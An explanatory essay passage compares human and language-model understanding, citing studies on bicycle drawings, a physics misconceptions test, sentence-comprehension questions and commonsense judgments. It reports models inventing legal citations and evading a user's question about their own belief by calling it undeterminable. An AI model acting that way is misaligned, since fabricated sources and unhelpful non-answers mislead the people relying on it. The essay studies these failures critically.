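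A lower rating doesn't prove ignorance, though. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain how a zip works also lowered their ratings for how snow forms. Trying to explain a zip doesn't show people how well they understand snow, so they had probably become more cautious in general. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, points out that even people who only copied out a text lowered their ratings somewhat. Some people may also have rated themselves highly at first because they misunderstood the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works.

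### Drawing a bicycle

The psychologist Rebecca Lawson avoided the problem of ratings by testing what people knew. In experiments from 2006, she gave them an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. They also had to pick the correct position of each part from four pictures, in case some of them understood bicycles but couldn't draw.

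She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle. Some people drew a frame that joined the two wheels, which would make steering impossible. The most common mistake in the drawings was to run the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned.

| People tested | Number | At least one serious error in the drawing | At least one serious error in choosing pictures |
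|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Non-experts who could see a real bicycle | 58 | 16% | 12% |
| Cycling enthusiasts | 68 | 9% | 13% |

The hint in the second row evidently didn't help. That group had a higher error rate, which Lawson attributes mostly to its larger share of women. Women made more errors than men throughout, perhaps partly because they had less experience with bicycles.

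About half of the people in the first two rows combined made a serious error in the drawing. Someone who chose pictures at random would make at least one mistake 98% of the time (1 − (1/4)³), so they weren't guessing. They knew roughly what a bicycle looks like but had not worked out how its parts fit together. Yet almost all of them could ride one. Of the participants who rarely or never cycled, 97% had learned how.

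A current chatbot can explain that a bicycle's chain connects the pedals to the back wheel, and why a chain around the front wheel would get in the way of steering. That is a better explanation than about half of Lawson's non-experts could give. It is weak evidence that the chatbot understands bicycles, since many texts explain them. But it is good evidence against the assumption that the people whom models outscore have a deeper understanding that the quiz didn't measure. Many of them can ride a bicycle, which is a different ability from understanding how one works.

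### Knowing who knows

People manage with such thin explanations partly because other people know the rest. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, calls people's everyday theories "a mess", full of gaps and sometimes contradictions. A child may insist that all birds fly, that a penguin is a bird and that penguins can't fly. But Keil argues that individual scientists have gaps too, and that science works because they know whom to rely on. Most psychologists who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signals become a picture, so they trust the physicists and programmers who do understand it. They don't trust everyone who has an opinion about the brain, such as an astrologer.

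This reliance on others is useful, but it also leads people to think they understand more than they do. Almost everyone knows that humans need oxygen, for example, but few can say why. Wilson describes an experiment in which people read about made-up phenomena and rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easily accessible, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that search engines and AI could have the same effect, because people may mistake what they can look up for what they know.

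Most of what people know about the world is second-hand, so if models' knowledge is inferior because it comes from reading, most of people's knowledge is inferior too. Very few people who know that the Earth goes around the Sun have checked it, and most could not say what observation would settle the question. People do have a sense of which expert to ask and when to doubt them, which a quiz score doesn't reflect. Models need a similar sense when they use a search tool, and they also risk trusting a bad source.

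The answer also depends on whether "people" means individuals or a society. A chatbot that explains bicycles better than most individuals hasn't beaten their community, which includes bicycle mechanics. Similarly, a model could outscore most individuals on MMLU without beating the imaginary team of 57 specialists.

### A physics test built around misconceptions

The Force Concept Inventory is a test meant to catch students who know the laws of motion but don't understand them. Its 30 multiple-choice questions describe everyday situations and need no calculation, and the wrong options reflect common student mistakes. For example, many students think that when a lorry hits a small car, the lorry exerts the greater force. The two forces are equal by Newton's third law, but a student can recite that law and still choose the wrong answer.

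Teachers commonly use the test to measure what students learn from a course in Newtonian physics, according to *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025). Researchers usually report the gain, g, which is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves:

g = (score after − score before) ÷ (100 − score before)

In 1998 the physicist Richard Hake compared results on this test, or a closely related one, from about 6,500 students in 62 introductory courses. On average, classes made 23% of the possible improvement in traditional lecture courses and 48% in courses where students worked actively on problems and got immediate feedback by discussing them. A class that began with 45% right would therefore finish with about 58% after traditional teaching and 71% after the more active kind.

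These students had heard the lectures and had a textbook, so a lack of reading can't be the main reason they kept most of their errors. They had spent their lives pushing furniture and throwing balls, and had formed ideas about force that work well enough for those purposes but are wrong. The test is hard for people partly because of their experience of the world, which supporters of the argument often say models lack.

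Models soon did well on it. The physicist Colin West reported in 2023 that ChatGPT's answers with GPT-3.5 suggested something close to a minimal grasp of Newtonian mechanics, while its answers with GPT-4 were close to expert level, with a few notable exceptions. *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) reports a broader test, in which GPT-4o received physics tests of this type as images in many languages. The model outscored the average student who had been taught the material in every subject except laboratory skills, but it did worse on questions that required interpreting a picture than on those it could answer from the text.

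Models also outscore people on a test designed to go beyond recall, so their lead can't be explained only by quizzes rewarding isolated facts. But a model's score is weaker evidence of understanding than the same score from a student. The wrong options tempt people because of their experience with things like pushing furniture, which a model lacks. It has learned from text, and much of the text about forces comes from people who know the right answer and warn against the wrong one. The Inventory is also more than thirty years old, so models were probably trained on discussions of its questions.

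*Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* describes having a model translate a physics test and also answer it before and after translation, to help check that the physics is unchanged. The test has 33 translations on PhysPort, a website for physics teachers, but many languages are still missing. The check would make little sense if the model had only memorised the English answers, although a model could also answer correctly by recognising a famous question in another language.

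### Who kissed whom

On some tests that nearly everyone finds easy, people beat the models of a few years ago. For *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 questions such as "If John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, did Mary deceive Lucy?" They tested 400 people and seven models, six of the models in December 2023 and Gemini in February 2024. They asked each question three times, either requiring a one-word answer or setting no limit on length.

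The models as a group did no better than chance. Dentella and colleagues' regression allows a rough comparison for a typical question:

| | Correct, any length | Correct, one word |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 96% | about 95% |
| Models | about 44% | about 69% |

The models did worse when they could give longer answers, because those answers often contradicted themselves. When a sentence stated that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, Gemini answered that it was uncertain whether Franck was read to, partly because the sentence did not specify what John was reading. The models were also less consistent than people. Bard, the least consistent, gave the same answer all three times on 66% of the questions, while a typical person did so on about 91%.

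These are real failures that people did not share. But the models' average combines very different results, since GPT-4 got 83% right and Bard did worse than chance. Dentella and colleagues add that 51 people got everything right and GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 was far from perfect, but that comparison is still a little unfair, because each person gave 60 answers and each model 240. Someone who was right 99% of the time would get a perfect score in about 55% of sets of 60 answers, but in only 9% of sets of 240.

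Dentella and colleagues' conclusion that models lack a real understanding of language was reasonable for the weaker models of 2023, but it is a poor guide to those of 2026. In June 2026, Lappin cited an argument by Oh and Linzen that current models generally surpass people on most linguistic tasks. A model can refer back to every word of a long passage, even after a person would have started to forget the beginning. Models that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle world would be very unlikely to do no better than chance on questions about who kissed whom.

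### Telling a belief from a fact

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested another skill that seems easy, acknowledging that someone believes something false. They built 13,000 questions from 500 true and 500 false statements and tested fifteen models from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

The models got about 86% right in factual scenarios, but when a user stated a false belief and asked whether they held it, the models said yes only 54.4% of the time. In one example, the user says they believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then asks, "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?" The answer is yes, but GPT-4o said that this could not be determined.

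In 2021, GPT-3 had repeated the same myth about knuckles as fact, whereas the later model had trouble acknowledging that the user believed it. When the false belief belonged to a third person, the models' accuracy rose to 80.7%, which suggests that they could usually distinguish a belief from the facts. A likely cause of the lower score on users' own beliefs is later training that rewards models for correcting users, or for not presuming to know what they think. If so, the failure is partly in how the models learned to respond to users, but it would still matter to a patient who wanted a chatbot to understand what they were afraid of.

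The problem had not gone away in 2025, as the research that Euronews reported found it in newer models too.

### Common sense without an answer key

Both of those tests have clear answers, but questions of common sense often don't, as Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) found in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They had 2,046 people each judge 50 statements from a set of 4,407. People said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most others would. Of the 21 people who judged "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed and nine did not.

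Since there was no answer key, the researchers scored each person and each of 35 models against the majority. Consensus is the share of statements on which a respondent agrees with the majority, and awareness is the share on which they correctly predict its view. The overall score is:

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

The models averaged 71.9%, and 25 of the 35 scored below the median person. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model, did best and beat 64.5% of the people. GPT-4 and GPT-5 were no better than some much smaller models, so general ability did not guarantee a high score here.

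The score measures agreement with the majority, so this result doesn't show that people understand the world better. Someone who predicts the majority perfectly but disagrees with it on a fifth of the statements, each time because the majority is wrong, would score √(0.8 × 1), or 89%. Someone who predicts it perfectly and agrees with it on everything, including its mistakes, would score 100%. The people also helped set the majority they were scored against, although Nguyen and colleagues found similar results with a version of the score designed to remove this advantage.

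The study is more informative about the averaging reading, the idea that models repeat what most people say. A model that did this would have scored close to 100% and beaten nearly everyone. But most of the models scored below the median, so they weren't reliably reproducing the majority view.

### Different kinds of mistakes

People forget things, get tired and lose track of long sentences. Models don't tire and can use details from far back in a text, but they can be worse than people at ignoring information. In an experiment Lappin describes, people and models saw a picture and then rated how natural a sentence sounded. The picture pulled the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale but had little effect on people's.

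Models can also fail when a familiar problem appears in unfamiliar words. One study that Lappin reviews rewrote standard optimisation problems, such as fitting the most items into a bag without exceeding a weight limit, as everyday stories. The models' results depended on the presentation. On the textbook versions, a simple rule that always took the best-looking next step did as well as most of the models. The study tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which newer models have replaced, and it did not test people. People can also fail when a problem is reworded, as Feynman's students did when they had to apply Brewster's law to sunlight on a bay.

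Inventing a source seems to be a less human mistake. A person who forgets where they read something usually says so or names the wrong book, while a model may produce a title, authors and page numbers for a work that doesn't exist. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. Legal writing contains citations, so a model trained to continue such text tends to supply them whether or not it has a real case to cite. Readers are badly prepared for this because a precise reference from a person is a sign that they looked something up.

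Mistakes also spread differently among people than through a model. If one of your friends misremembers a fact, another may correct them. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so it can give millions of people the same wrong answer, and asking it again is a poor way to check. But a developer who finds the error can correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do for people's misconceptions about force.

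### What a quiz leaves out

Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability that people can show in three ways. They can control something, for example by repairing it when it fails. They can predict what it will do, including in circumstances that have not arisen. Or they can explain it. On his view, someone may be able to control and predict something without being able to put their knowledge into words, so a written test can miss much of what they understand.

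A person who draws a bicycle's chain in the wrong place can still feel that a tyre is flat, or lean into a corner without knowing why it works, while a model that has only read about bicycles can do neither. Some current models act well in settings made of text or pixels, such as the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. But GPT-4o's weakest subject on the physics tests was laboratory skills, and a good explanation of how to solder a wire is little evidence that a system could control a soldering iron.

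People also learn from far fewer words. A teenager has heard something like 100 million words, while a model trains on trillions of tokens, at least ten thousand times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because the teenager has also learned from seeing and handling things, and knows nothing about most of the subjects and languages the model has covered. Once trained, a model can also learn a pattern from two or three examples in its prompt. Still, Lappin concludes that models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks.

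The third ability is to correct a belief through experience. Lawson gives an example from her own life. She was an experienced scuba diver whose weight belt left her barely buoyant. One night she jumped into a harbour wearing her own belt and carrying two more for her friends, and sank to the bottom. She had known for years that the belts were heavy, but she didn't realise that three would sink her until she was in the water. That one experience was probably enough to teach her.

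A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. It can take a correction into account for the rest of a conversation, and some products save notes for later, but a mistake that one user points out can reappear with the next. Suzgun and colleagues describe a user who told GPT-4o that they believed Geoffrey Hinton had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Because its training data was out of date, GPT-4o denied both that Hinton had won and that the user believed he had. A search tool would have supplied the news without changing the weights.

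Experience corrects people only when a mistake has consequences they can notice. Many people turn a thermostat all the way up to heat a room faster, which usually doesn't work, and they can do it for decades because the room gets warm anyway. Someone who thinks only 20% of girls in the poorest countries finish primary school may never meet anything in daily life that contradicts it. Much of what factual quizzes cover is like this. People's ability to learn from the world is an advantage over models, but it helps them little with the questions on which models outscore them.

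### "People make mistakes too"

When critics list a model's failures, its defenders often reply that people make mistakes too. This is a good reply to anyone who holds models to a stricter standard than people. If one failure to apply a law of physics proves that a model doesn't understand it, then most students who finish a physics course don't understand it either. A critic can accept that conclusion, and Keil comes close to doing so, but by that standard the model does no worse than the people it outscores.

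However, this reply works only for tests that many people also fail, such as those on the bicycle and Newton's laws. Nearly everyone can tell whether Mary deceived Lucy, so a defender of the 2023 models would need to show that something other than a lack of understanding caused their failure on that question, or concede the point.

Even where the reply works, it only removes an objection. Flipping a coin gives the wrong answer to half of all true-or-false questions, and those mistakes don't make the coin more like a person who understands the questions. We believe that people understand things despite their errors because of what else they can do. One of Lawson's participants found the fault in their own drawing and explained, "I did not think long enough about the front wheel turning". If a model can find and explain its own mistake in the same way, that is some evidence of understanding.
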